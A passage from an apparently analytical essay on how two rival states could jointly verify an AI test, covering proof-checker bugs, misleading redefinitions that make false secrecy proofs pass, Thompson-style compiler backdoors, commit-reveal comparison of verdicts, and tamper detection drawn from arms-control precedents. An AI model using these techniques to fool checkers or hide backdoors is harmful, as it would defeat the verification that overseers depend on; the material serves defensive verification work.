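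The Lean community responded with more checkers. Breitner (2026) counted five in February on a public testing site, the Lean Kernel Arena. By 28 November the site listed 36 entries, written in languages that include Rust, Haskell, COBOL and assembly code. Of these, 15 rejected all of the site's 97 invalid proofs. The fastest checked Lean's main mathematics library in about a minute of computing time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel. Some entries are variants of others, so there are fewer than 36 independent programs. The code of one well-known entry, lean4lean, derives from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to the site's page *Checker "lean4lean"*.

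A checker can also work perfectly and still accept a proof of a misleading statement. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example, in which the first line redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication and the second proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's standard checks accepted it. In the AI test, a hostile drafter could redefine Knows(A, q) so that it is never true, and every secrecy proof would then succeed. Lean's guide to validating proofs recommends that the person checking a suspicious proof write the statement independently and use a tool called comparator to confirm that the proof matches it. The two states could do the same, each writing the property list in the checker's language from the agreed text. They would still need several checkers, because some of the 2026 bugs defeated comparator unless the user added an external checker, according to the Lean project.

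The other surprising proof was correct. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in "How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science" (2026). The hypothesis is that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT, a basic logic problem, in time 2^o(n) for n variables, so the time must grow exponentially. Many results about the difficulty of other problems relied on it and have now lost that support. No experiment could have settled the question, because the hypothesis concerns arbitrarily large problems. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Skeptics could therefore check the result without trusting OpenAI or knowing how its AI had found it. Anthropic posted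 its own refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

The false Collatz disproof three months earlier had given readers good reason to want more than a proof that passes a checker, and a simpler proof is easier for people to follow. Two rival states could likewise ask for a short, readable argument alongside each machine-checked proof. The minimal proofs that scyther-proof generates are close to such arguments.

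### Programs that fail together

If one checker accepts a false proof with probability p and another with probability q, both accept it with probability pq, provided their failures are independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption for ordinary software in "An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming" (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defense system. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million random inputs. The programs were individually reliable, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

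The programmers tended to make mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Shared difficulty also seems a plausible explanation for the August bug that the kernel had in common with nanoda. The Collatz proof shows a further problem that random inputs cannot reveal. Its inventor chose the one input on which two unrelated bugs coincided, so pq is not useful for assessing the risk from a hostile prover.

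A verifier from State B's own laboratories would not necessarily be more independent. SmartVerif, which researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China presented in 2020, uses machine learning to guide Tamarin's search, so it still depends on Tamarin. An older Chinese tool, SPVT (2006), is a separate program but uses the same general kind of logical rules as ProVerif. The AstraVer tools from Russia's Institute for System Programming check operating-system code and build on Frama-C, a French platform. No Russian protocol verifier of comparable maturity seems to be public. Either country would gain independence faster by writing a small proof checker than by writing a new verifier like Tamarin.

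Some proof languages are easier to write a checker for than others. A checker for Metamath, a very simple language for mathematical proofs, fits into a few hundred lines of Python, and volunteers have written many. Lean's logic is much richer, which makes proofs easier to write but checkers harder to write correctly.

### The compiler and the machine

B may read every line of its checker's source code and still run a program that does something else. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with a hidden backdoor. When it compiled the login program, it made the program accept a secret password. When it compiled a clean copy of its own source code, it added both tricks to the new compiler, so every later version would contain them even though the source did not. A compiler could similarly recognize a proof checker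 and make it accept any file that contained a particular number.

David Wheeler developed a test for this called diverse double-compiling. Suppose B has a suspect compiler C and its source code s, and compiling s with C reproduces C exactly. B also needs a second compiler T of unrelated origin, which can be slow and primitive.

1. B compiles s with T. The result, C₁, differs from C bit by bit, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as s prescribes.
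2. B compiles s again, this time with C₁, and obtains C₂.
3. B compares C₂ with C. If the compiler is honest, C and C₁ are two versions of the same program, so they must give the same output for the same input, and C₂ is identical to C.

If C has Thompson's backdoor and T does not, C₂ will be clean and will not match C. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the test works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler from earlier work by Wolfgang Goerigk. Each state could choose its own T, so a backdoor would escape notice only if it were present in C and in compilers from both countries. A match shows only that C corresponds to its source, s, so people would still have to read s to find a backdoor written into it.

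Another approach is to build compilers in stages from a program small enough for an engineer to inspect by hand. In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes free software, announced that it could build its compilers this way from a program of 357 bytes. The process still needs a working operating system and a processor.

Proof can also cover part of this gap. *Computational Reflection, Theorem Provers and Verification* (Myreen, 2019) describes a proof for Milawa, a theorem prover with a kernel of about 2,000 lines of Lisp. Milawa runs on a Lisp system of about 7,000 machine instructions, and the proof connects those instructions to the rules of Milawa's logic. B would then no longer have to trust a compiler, but it would have to trust that the processor behaves according to its mathematical description.

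The Lean bugs show that this matters in practice even without a saboteur. The August release notes describe a counter in Lean's runtime system that could overflow on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. An attacker could use the overflow to prove a false statement. The notes also warn that old versions of GMP, an arithmetic library, could make Lean accept wrong results. Checkers that did not use these components were safe. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a bogus proof that worked only because it told Lean to trust its own compiler. Lean lists that extra assumption on request, so the states should agree in advance on which assumptions a proof may contain.

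State B is therefore best protected if its checker shares as little as possible with State A's, whether programming language, libraries or chip. China and Russia both have their own processor designs, and a small checker can run on a slow processor. To falsify the result, a doctored chip would also have to recognize a checker that its designer had never seen.

### Comparing verdicts

If A announces its verdict first, B may be tempted to copy it to save effort, or to adjust its own report. A simple procedure prevents both.

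1. The states put the protocol model, the threat model, the property list and the permitted assumptions into one file F and compute its hash h. If they trust different hash functions, they can use both, and a forger would need a second file that matches F under each.
2. Each state runs its own tools on its own computers, within time limits that both have agreed.
3. Each state writes down a verdict for every property (proved, attack found, or no answer), together with the hashes of its proofs and attack traces. It then sends a commitment, which is the hash of its own name, h, the list of verdicts v and a long random number r. For State A this is H(A, h, v, r).
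4. After both commitments have arrived, the states reveal v and r, and each checks that the other's values match.
5. They exchange the proofs and traces and resolve the differences.

The random number is necessary because nine properties with three possible verdicts each give only 3⁹ = 19,683 lists. Without it, if B had no proofs or traces to include, A could hash every list and recognize B's. The name stops A from sending B's commitment back as its own, waiting for B to reveal v and r, and then repeating them.

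A disagreement is easiest to resolve when one side has an attack trace. Suppose B reports that someone can learn its questions and A reports a proof that nobody can. A short program or an engineer can replay B's trace one rule at a time, checking at each step that the facts the rule needs are present, that repeated letters have the same value, and that the attacker can construct every message it delivers from what it already knows. If every step follows and the trace reaches the forbidden state, the property is false, whatever A's software reported. If a step does not follow, either B's tool has raised a false alarm or the two tools have interpreted the file differently.

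An attack on a comparison takes more work to confirm, because the trace shows only what happens in one system. B also has to show that the other system has no matching run. DeepSec can do this for a small number of sessions.

A proof for Isabelle or Lean is also easy to pass on, because A can check it with its own programs. A result of "no answer" gives the other side nothing to examine. The search may have run out of time or memory, or the tool's simplifications may have been too crude. Meier and colleagues showed, though, that for certain secrecy properties an attack always exists when scyther-proof's search stops without a proof. But a search that never stops shows nothing, and no outsider can tell whether a state really tried.

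### When one state keeps an attack to itself

State A might find a way to learn B's questions and decide to use it rather than report it. Because both sides commit before they reveal, A has to make this decision without knowing whether B has found the same attack. Let p be the probability that B has found it, V the value to A of using it later, and L the cost to A of being exposed as dishonest or incompetent. Concealing the attack pays if

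(1 − p)V > pL, or equivalently p < V / (V + L).

If A would gain nine times as much from the attack as it would lose from exposure, it will conceal the attack unless it thinks B has at least a 90 percent chance of finding it. A would also probably lose little from exposure, because it can commit to "no answer" and later say that its software timed out.

The procedure therefore cannot rely on honest reports. It is safer to accept a property only when both states have checked a finished proof of it, because A then has no attack within the model to hide. This would work for the secrecy of B's questions, but not yet for the comparisons and probably not for freshness. In those cases, the two states would have to rely on verifiers and their own experts to look for attacks.

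A could still exploit a secret bug in the checkers to write a convincing proof of a false property, as Kumar did for Collatz. Kumar could tailor his proof to nanoda because nanoda's code is public. B can make this much harder by writing a checker that A has never seen and keeping it private until A has committed to its proof file. A can then only guess which mistakes B's programmers made. B might use a private checker to reject valid proofs, so it should have to identify the exact step that fails, which A can examine without seeing the program.

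Publishing the protocol model would raise p for everyone, because outside researchers could find the attack too. The rewards that Bucknall and colleagues propose would give them a reason to report it. Both governments should also keep the proof files and run them through every new checker. If a proof fails, engineers can usually determine within days whether the property is false or only needs a new proof. The consequences for the tests depend on the agreement.

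## Connecting the proved model to equipment both sides use

Suppose State A and State B have both checked every proof. State A then delivers a server to the test site, and State B must decide whether to load its questions onto it. The proofs apply to the server only if its chips and programs match the protocol model.

A mismatch can arise between the protocol model and the program, or between the program and the machine that runs it. Engineers can close much of the gap between model and program with further proofs. States have to rely on inspection, random selection and physical control to find out whether the machine runs the right program and does nothing else. Arms-control engineers have studied these methods for decades.

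### From the protocol model to the program

Let S be the program. Its runs consist of low-level events, such as reading bytes from the network, so engineers first define how these correspond to events in the model. They then have to prove that

Tr(S, T) ⊆ Tr(P, T),

where Tr(S, T) contains every run of the program under the threat model T, translated into the model's events. A single-run property that holds for every trace of the model then also holds for every run of the program.

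The usual proof goes one step at a time. Engineers pair each state of the program with a state of the model and show that the starting states match. They then show that whenever the program takes a step, the model can take a matching step, or stay where it is, and the two states still match afterward. By induction, every run of the program, however long, matches a run that the model allows.

In rule 3 of the AI test, B sends its questions only if the report contains the random number n that B is waiting for. In the program, this might take a hundred lines that read bytes, split them into fields, check the signature and compare two numbers. If a programmer compares only the first byte of each number, about one old report in 256 will pass. The program can then send the questions when rule 3 forbids it, so the proof fails at that comparison. The engineers also have to prove that two different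 messages never have the same bytes, because otherwise the program might read a random number as a key.

Some statements on the property list can be true of the model but false of the program. A program that does nothing satisfies the condition above, so the states have to show separately that an honest run can finish. Comparisons can also fail for the program. Suppose the model lets the enclave send two messages in either order, and the program uses one order for questions about viruses and the other for questions about toxins. The model allows every run of the program, but A can tell the topic from the order. The states should remove such free choices from the model or prove the comparison again for the program.

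Proofs of this kind exist for real software. The seL4 proofs connect the security properties of a small operating-system kernel to its executable code, and the CompCert proof shows that a C compiler's output behaves like the source program. But seL4 has only about 10,000 lines of code, far fewer than the drivers and machine-learning libraries on an AI server. The two states would therefore have to put the protocol's checks into a small, separate program and treat the rest of the software as potentially malicious.

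*Tools for Authentication* (White, 2008) defines authenticating software as determining that it "performs only its intended purpose" and does so correctly and reliably over many years. The word "only" matters because a saboteur can leave every required function intact and add another. The condition above rules out added functions that show up in the model's events, but not a radio signal from the chip.

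### Who touches the machine last

Arms-control engineers divide the remaining work into two processes. Equipment authentication gives the inspecting party confidence that a device works as agreed and that nobody has altered it. Equipment certification gives the host confidence that the device is safe and will not leak the host's secrets. In a nuclear inspection, each side mainly needs one of the two. In the AI test, both states put a secret into the same machine and want a correct result, so each needs both.

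Certification and authentication conflict. To certify a device, the host wants to open it without inspectors present. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, call this a prime opportunity for tampering. To authenticate the device, the inspectors want to examine it in their own laboratory, where they could also add a hidden transmitter. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, observe that both parties typically want to be the last to access the equipment.

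Secrecy causes a similar problem. An information barrier protects the host's secrets by showing the inspectors only a red or green light. They cannot tell from the light alone whether a green result is correct or whether a broken or altered device would show green for any object. If the device erases its measurements, as the host will want, the inspectors will have no measurements to examine later.

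The parties agree more about what makes a good design. MacArthur and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States wrote one list of design principles and crossed out those that only one side needed. Both sides want simple, modular and fully documented equipment in which each can inspect every part. Only the host needs a device that reveals no secrets when it fails and holds none when switched off. The inspecting party depends heavily on seals and other ways to detect tampering, which the host does not because it already controls the building.

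Ordinary testing cannot establish that equipment matches the proved model, because the equipment may contain what Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, calls a "hidden switch", a feature that makes it behave correctly during tests and give false results in use. He recommends that states buy parts and compilers anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. This would be difficult with advanced AI chips, because the few companies that sell them know their large customers. For certification, he also recommends checks for radio and acoustic emissions and for side channels. For example, the short duration of a measurement can reveal that an object is strongly radioactive, even if the equipment displays only a green light.

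### One design built in two countries

The closest precedent for a jointly designed device is a project by the United Kingdom, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has none. From 2007 they studied how inspectors could follow the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one. In *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), the two governments describe an information barrier they designed together. Each country built its own prototype from the shared design, using standard commercial electronics.

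The device combined a gamma-ray detector with an electronic unit. The unit compared the detected energies with those of the declared material, showed a green or red light and then deleted the data. Because the output was limited, the two governments considered joint design essential for confidence in the result. They also made the parts easy to swap. Before a measurement, inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the removed one. Afterward, they could in principle examine everything except the module that had processed the secret data.

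In June 2009 the two countries tried the barrier in a mock inspection in Norway. They swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed state and the United Kingdom sending the inspectors. A cobalt-60 source stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times over several days, and it confirmed the expected source each time. Both teams were highly confident that they had met their obligations.

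That confidence did not come from authenticating the equipment the inspectors used inside the dismantlement facility, all of which the host supplied. The two governments call authentication and certification vital, but during the exercise the participants only pretended that both had taken place. The exercise therefore shows that two allies could agree on a design, build it twice and use it, but it gives no evidence that a suspicious inspector could have detected a rigged device.

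The inspectors also could not confirm that the object was the declared weapon. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the initialization problem. It closely resembles State B's fear that A will load a tamer model. For AI, Harack's cryptographic commitment partly addresses the problem, but no equivalent exists for an old warhead.

The project measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the device could by then check, in a laboratory, whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes exceeded an agreed threshold. The two governments had written its software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, to find out whether one version was easier to authenticate. The Ada version depends on a compiler, which could contain a backdoor like Thompson's. The assembly version needs only a simpler translation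 program, but is generally harder to read.

*Software Development and Authentication for Arms Control Information Barriers* (Evans, 2015) describes one way formal methods can help verify the software in an information barrier. It cites SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that supports proofs about programs; MALPAS, an automatic analysis tool; and solvers that settle the logical questions such proofs raise. For an information barrier, the central property would be that the green light appears only when the ratio exceeds the threshold. This corresponds to one property on the AI test's list, that the result is what the agreed code computes. It does not cover messages between parties who may cheat.

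Norway and the United Kingdom call their device a research tool and say it would be challenging to use in the field. They recommend that treaty partners write a thorough design specification together, covering the data to collect, the analysis, and every aspect of hardware and software. They also warn that engineers must know the inspection procedure before they can determine which risks authentication has to address. Two states preparing the AI test should therefore choose the hardware and write the threat model at the same time.

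### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States and Russia tried something similar with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to verify plutonium from weapons programs while its shape and composition remained secret. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, recount that the parties considered every available measurement method and found that the raw data from each could reveal secrets. They therefore chose an information barrier and agreed on three conditions for a pass:

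- plutonium is present;
- the amount of plutonium-240 is at most one-tenth of the amount of plutonium-239;
- the mass exceeds a minimum agreed for each facility.

Negotiators had turned the vague aim of verifying weapons material into a short list of measurable properties. They had dropped the more ambitious aim of establishing that an item came from a warhead, because the parties judged that checking this would pose too great a security risk. Experts built and demonstrated a prototype of the barrier.

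The working group did not resolve how to authenticate the equipment. It considered having the IAEA build the device and the two states review it, but a review might have taken 18 months. It preferred to have the states build several copies. The IAEA would take one away to examine and seal the rest. The group also did not decide what would happen if a measurement gave an unexpected result.

The project ended mostly for political reasons. The United States wanted to submit whole warhead components, while Russia wanted to melt its components into two-kilogram balls first, and new governments in both countries had other priorities. The working group concluded that no technical problem would prevent the agency from doing the job. That seems optimistic, since the agency still had no settled way to tell whether anyone had tampered with its equipment. The technical annexes remain confidential, so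 outsiders cannot check how far the experts got.

### Choosing between identical sets

The United States and the Soviet Union had already put one solution into a binding agreement. Their *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974) limited explosions to 150 kilotons. A new verification protocol, which took effect with the treaty in 1990, let each side use its own instruments to measure the shock wave at the other's test site. The testing state feared that these instruments would also collect secrets about the weapon, while the verifying state feared that its hosts would tamper with them.

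The protocol deals with both fears in this way:

1. The testing state first inspects a sample set, with diagrams and instructions, and approves the design.
2. For a particular test, the verifying state brings two identical sets of its main recording equipment in sealed containers.
3. On arrival, the testing state picks one set for use and adds its own seals to those already on the containers.
4. It may inspect the other set for up to 30 days without the verifying state present.
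5. The chosen set travels to the test site under both states' seals, and each state checks its own seals before removing them.

The testing state does not open the set that will take the measurement before the verifying state's team receives it, so it has no chance to alter that set unsupervised. The verifying state does not know in advance which set its hosts will dismantle. For cables and sensors, the testing state also mixes the parts of both sets at random into two new sets before it chooses. For some other equipment, the verifying state may bring only one set, but the testing state then inspects the items that will be used.

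If the verifying state has hidden a transmitter in one of two sets, the testing state has a 1/2 chance of choosing the honest set for use and finding the transmitter in the other, assuming that inspections always succeed. With n sets, of which one goes into use and the rest undergo inspection, the altered set escapes only if the testing state happens to choose it. The chance of catching it beforehand is

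1 − 1/n = (n − 1)/n.

Ten sets would raise the chance from 50 to 90 percent. A cheating state could alter more than one set, but this makes discovery more likely. Suppose it alters m of n sets, and each inspection of an altered set finds the change with probability d, independently of the others. The probability that an altered set goes into use and nobody notices beforehand is

(m/n)(1 − d)^(m−1).

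The table shows this probability if the cheating state chooses the best m.

| Identical sets | Inspection finds a change at least half the time | Inspection finds a change one time in five | Inspection never finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 100% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% | 100% |

Moderately good inspection is enough, because at d = 1/2 a cheating state already does no better by altering extra sets. But random selection does not protect against differences that inspectors cannot recognize, or against a flaw in the approved design itself.

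The treaty improves these odds by letting the testing state inspect the used set for another 30 days after the explosion. The verifying state's personnel may not return to their recording equipment alone in the meantime, so they cannot remove a transmitter before it is found. The inspection may come too late to protect the secret, but the risk of exposure gives the verifying state a reason not to cheat. The testing state may also erase the equipment's memory before returning it, and the treaty does not count this as damage.

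These rules mainly protect the testing state, which did not build the equipment. For warhead inspections, MacArthur and colleagues propose an arrangement that instead protects the inspecting party against a rigged device. The two sides design the device together, the host certifies several copies, and the inspecting party randomly picks one for use and at least one to take home. In either arrangement, the party that did not have the last private access to the equipment should make the selection.

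For the AI test, State A could deliver ten servers and let B choose one to use. B could take apart the other nine at home, which is affordable for a small test but not for a cluster of thousands of chips. After the run, neither state could take the used server home, because it might still contain the other's secret. Both states would therefore have to be present for the treaty's final inspection, or they would have to destroy the server together.

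### Looking for tampering with random settings

A state may also want to know whether someone has altered a device since its last inspection. Vavrek and colleagues developed physical differential fuzz testing to check radiation detectors for such changes. In software, fuzz testing means feeding a program random inputs to find bugs. Here, inspectors run a detector they trust through a secret random sequence of settings and record its output. When the host returns the detector, they repeat the sequence and look for differences.

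Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched detector gives slightly different counts each time. If x_j and y_j are the counts in energy channel j before and after, and there are J channels, the researchers compute

χ²/ν = (1/J) Σ (x_j − y_j)² / (x_j + y_j).

A value near 1 means that chance alone could explain the difference, while a much larger value suggests tampering or some other change.

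They tested this by attacking their own detector. They altered a common software library as it loaded, so that a check of the measurement program's source code would find nothing. Between two and three o'clock, the altered library duplicated 10 percent of the counts, which would let a host remove a tenth of a weapon's nuclear material without the detector showing a drop. The random settings included the clock, and 38 of 100 measurements with the altered detector exceeded the alarm threshold, compared with none with the untouched one. A second attack, in which the software monitored the total count and corrected it whenever it looked wrong, triggered 70 alarms out of 100, though the untouched detector also seems to have caused one false alarm when it started up.

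The method requires a record from before the host had access, and inspectors cannot add new settings to that record later. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) therefore compares the suspect detector with a different unit kept in a trusted laboratory. The researchers used three detectors from two manufacturers, and one of the detectors dated from 1985 or earlier. Ordinary differences between the units raised χ²/ν to between about 3 and 15 in most comparisons, so a fixed threshold no longer worked. When the researchers plotted the values against one of the settings, those from the attacked measurements lay clearly above a curve. But this attack duplicated half of all counts, so the experiment does not show how well the method would detect a subtler change.

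State B could use the same idea before it loads its questions. It could run a public AI model with random prompts and clock settings on the server and on an identical one at home, then compare the answers, running times and power use. These tests would have the same main weakness as tests with a harmless source, which Vavrek and colleagues note would not reveal an attack that activates only in the presence of weapons material. Random tests would almost never expose a chip that misbehaves only after it receives a particular 64-bit number, because each test has about a 1 in 18 billion billion chance of containing that number.

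Vavrek and colleagues also expect fuzz testing to be of limited use for information barriers, the equipment that needs it most, because these reveal only a few bits and offer few settings to vary. A state could fuzz the server before restricting its output to pass or fail, but someone could alter the server between the two steps.

### Open chips or separate devices

Proposals for AI hardware can require both states to trust the same chip, or let each trust only what it built. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) takes the shared approach, proposing to put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" that controls everything going in and out. The processor could sign statements about what the chip had done, run private tests of a model, or enforce rules set by several states. Opening the enclosure would erase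 the secret keys.

To earn rivals' trust, the design would be open source, and all relevant parties would monitor the supply chain. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but say that early ones may have to compromise on security. They also suggest blocking chips that do not install regular software updates, for example every three months. For two states with a proved specification, each update would change the program that the proof covers, so both would have to check a new proof before signing the update. If they failed to agree, chips could stop working.

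Opening the design does not show that a factory followed it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists as an open problem how to check whether a scan of a chip matches its design files. Scanning a modern chip in full detail usually destroys it, so states would have to scan a sample and infer the condition of the rest. If State A had altered 1 percent of 10,000 chips, scanning 300 at random would find at least one altered chip about 95 percent of the time. If A had altered a single chip, the chance of finding it would be 3 percent, and one chip that handles the questions might be enough to leak them.

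Baker and colleagues do not rely on chips alone. They describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors that measure physical signs such as power use;
- programs for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- each state's own intelligence work.

States could add the interception devices and sensors to some existing data centers, so they would not have to trust the AI chips. The interception devices still require both states to examine the same equipment, and the analysis may require a small computing cluster that both can guard. The authors expect that states could get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that depend on people could start sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

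A state that trusts only its own devices can keep them very simple. In the 2009 exercise, the host supplied the seals for containers. The inspectors coated the seals with glitter in glue, photographed the random pattern and used their own software to compare the photographs later. They did not have to trust the maker of the seals, because the host could not easily reproduce the pattern. The host could see that the glitter did not transmit anything.

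A similar arrangement could work for the AI test. Each state brings its own server to a shielded room at a shared site, and both servers run the agreed test. To get the result out to B:

1. B puts two secret random numbers into its server, one for "pass" and one for "fail", and gives A the hash of each without saying which is which.
2. A installs a simple gate of its own on the only line from B's server to the outside. At a fixed time, the gate forwards one message, and only if its hash matches one of the two.
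3. B's server sends the number for the result, and B recognizes it.

The gate lets B learn at most whether it received the first number, the second or nothing, even if B's server tries to send out the weights. A cannot turn a fail into a pass, because it cannot recover the other number from its hash. A second gate, built by B, would do the same for the result from A's server. If the servers disagree, the states know they have a dispute to investigate, but not who caused it.

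Both states have to trust the room, but neither has to trust the other's chips to keep a secret on that line or to compute its own result. Each server holds both secrets, so the walls and power supply must block every other signal, and neither server may leave intact. This is demanding, but each state can test the shielding with its own instruments, which is much easier than examining billions of transistors. The states also need to allow for small numerical differences between their chips, which can change a model's answer and occasionally turn a narrow pass into a fail.

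For an occasional test of one model, separate devices seem more practical, because they need no new AI chip and no agreement about who may manufacture it. They would not suit a lasting limit on how states train models in thousands of ordinary data centers, because the states could not turn them all into sealed rooms. Such a limit would require jointly vetted chips or monitoring devices, and the states would have to accept whatever risk remained after sampling them.

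## Technical procedures that rivals have already put into agreements

Arms-control negotiators have written exact rules for both choosing and using equipment. The United States and the Soviet Union included a method for supplying cryptographic keys in their hotline agreements. In 1995, the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed on a statistical test for nuclear warheads, detailed enough for a programmer to turn into code.

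### Who makes the keys

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, the United States took about 12 hours to receive, decode and translate a 3,000-word message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, according to Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline*. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. The annex to their *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) specifies who supplies the encryption machines and who makes the keys.

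The encryption was a one-time pad. If m is the message as a string of bits and k is a random key of the same length, the sender transmits

c = m ⊕ k,

where ⊕ gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 wherever they match. The receiver has a copy of the key and computes c ⊕ k, which is m. If the key is random, secret and never reused, an eavesdropper learns only the length of the message, even with unlimited computing power. Unlike RSA, the method rests on no mathematical assumption that could expire.

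Each government made the key tapes for the messages it sent and gave the other a copy. Crypto Museum reports that the Soviet side insisted on producing its own keys. Having each side make its own keys suits rivals, because a government that makes predictable keys mainly exposes its own messages. The annex also requires the Soviet embassy in Washington to handle the American tapes for the Moscow terminal, and the US embassy in Moscow to handle the Soviet tapes for Washington. Crypto Museum instead says that each embassy delivered its own country's tapes.

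The United States sold the Soviet Union four sets of the encryption machines, so the Soviet Union had to trust them. They came from STK, a Norwegian manufacturer with a reputation for neutrality, although it was a subsidiary of the American company ITT. Soviet engineers could check the machines' output themselves. A given message and tape have only one correct output, which a clerk can work out on paper, so a rigged machine could not hide information in the encrypted text without making a detectable error. This check would miss a concealed transmitter, but the United States was going to read the messages anyway, so a transmitter would have been useful only for overhearing drafts and conversations.

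A one-time pad does not reveal whether anyone has changed a message on the way. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. If a third country controlled part of it and correctly guessed the text m, it could replace the ciphertext c with c ⊕ m ⊕ m′ without needing the key. The receiver would decrypt this as m′, a different message of the same length. The annex's rules on encoding therefore provide secrecy but not authentication. The agencies that ran the link could write further instructions, which may have added authentication.

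In 1971 the two sides added satellite circuits and allowed each country several terminals. The *Annex to Agreement on Measures to Improve the U.S.A.-USSR Direct Communications Link* keeps the 1963 rule for supplying tapes but has each side copy them for its own terminals. With these copies, two terminals could encrypt messages m₁ and m₂ with the same stretch of tape. An eavesdropper could then combine the transmissions to cancel out the key and obtain m₁ ⊕ m₂, which is often enough to reconstruct both messages. The WPA2 attack exploits a similar reuse. The annex lets only one terminal connect at a time and requires procedures to keep the encoding equipment synchronized. These rules serve to prevent any part of a tape from being used twice, but the annex never states that requirement. A verifier would need it stated to prove that the rules satisfy it.

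The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) added fax machines to the link. Small computers combined the fax data with a key, which was random data stored on floppy disks. The United States sold the Soviet Union the equipment and gave it a specification of the key format. At first the United States also supplied the keys for both countries. Once the Soviet Union could produce disks, each country was to supply keys to the other. A page took 6 to 15 seconds to send at 4,800 bits per second, so it used up to 72,000 bits of key. A 360-kilobyte disk, a common size at the time, would have lasted at least 40 pages.

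In the first phase, the Soviet Union relied on the United States to make random keys and keep them secret from everyone else. If the keys on the American disks had been predictable, a third country could have read faxes from both capitals. Disks also posed a risk that paper tape did not. Each government eventually had to insert a disk from its rival into a computer, and nobody can tell by looking at random data whether it hides a program. The agreed format offered some protection, because the receiving computer could treat everything on the disk as numbers and reject any disk with the wrong layout.

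The hotline is a limited precedent for the AI test because Washington and Moscow wanted to share every message and used encryption only to keep outsiders from reading them. In the AI test, State A and State B have to protect their secrets from each other. They could borrow the rule that whoever owns a secret makes the key for it. State B could encrypt its questions with a one-time pad, but it would still have to get the key into the enclave without A seeing it.

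### A neutron test as an algorithm

The 1991 START treaty limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Inspectors sometimes had to confirm that an object was not a nuclear weapon, such as a cruise missile declared to be conventional or a piece of equipment mounted beside the warheads on a ballistic missile. In September 1995 the treaty's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission settled how to do this in Agreement 34, *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*. The agreement covers details ranging from the distance between detector and object to the models of pocket calculator.

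The test works because plutonium emits neutrons. Before the inspecting party could use its detectors, it had to give the host a sample of each item except the radioactive calibration source. The host had 30 days to accept or refuse the equipment. The inspecting party could then store up to three sets at the point where its inspectors entered the country. The host had five days to examine them and could partly take them apart, but only in the inspecting party's presence and without damaging them. Afterward the sets stayed in the inspecting party's tamper-proof containers until an arriving team chose one. This arrangement is related to the two-set rule for nuclear tests.

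The inspectors then confirmed that the detector worked:

1. They took two background counts with the calibration source at least three meters away. If the counts differed by more than 30 percent of their average, they took a third and compared it with the closer of the first two. If these also differed by more than 30 percent, they rejected the detector.
2. They placed the source against the detector and took two more counts, which also had to agree within 30 percent.
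3. They subtracted the average background from the average count and divided the result by the counting time multiplied by the source's known strength. This gave the detector's sensitivity, which had to be within 15 percent of the laboratory value marked on it.

At a background of 100 counts, about one pair in 30 would fail the first comparison by chance alone, so the third count keeps many good detectors from being rejected.

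The decision rule for the object itself is short:

1. The host takes two background counts at least ten meters from the object. Their average is B. If B is greater than 450, the host chooses another place and starts again.
2. The comparison number is T = B + 4√B, rounded up to a whole number.
3. The inspectors choose a point on the object and a distance between 7 centimeters and 2 meters. The host takes two counts there. Their average, rounded up, is A.
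4. If A is at most T, the object "is, in fact, a non-nuclear object". If A is greater than T, the inspection report records this.

For B = 100, the square root is 10, so T = 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. Counts of 131 and 144 average 137.5, which rounds up to 138, so the object passes, while an average of 141 would fail. For a cruise missile or its container, the inspectors could choose up to four points, and a high reading at any of them led to further inspection. For an object on the front of a ballistic missile, the procedure ends with the entry in the report.

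### What a programmer would have asked

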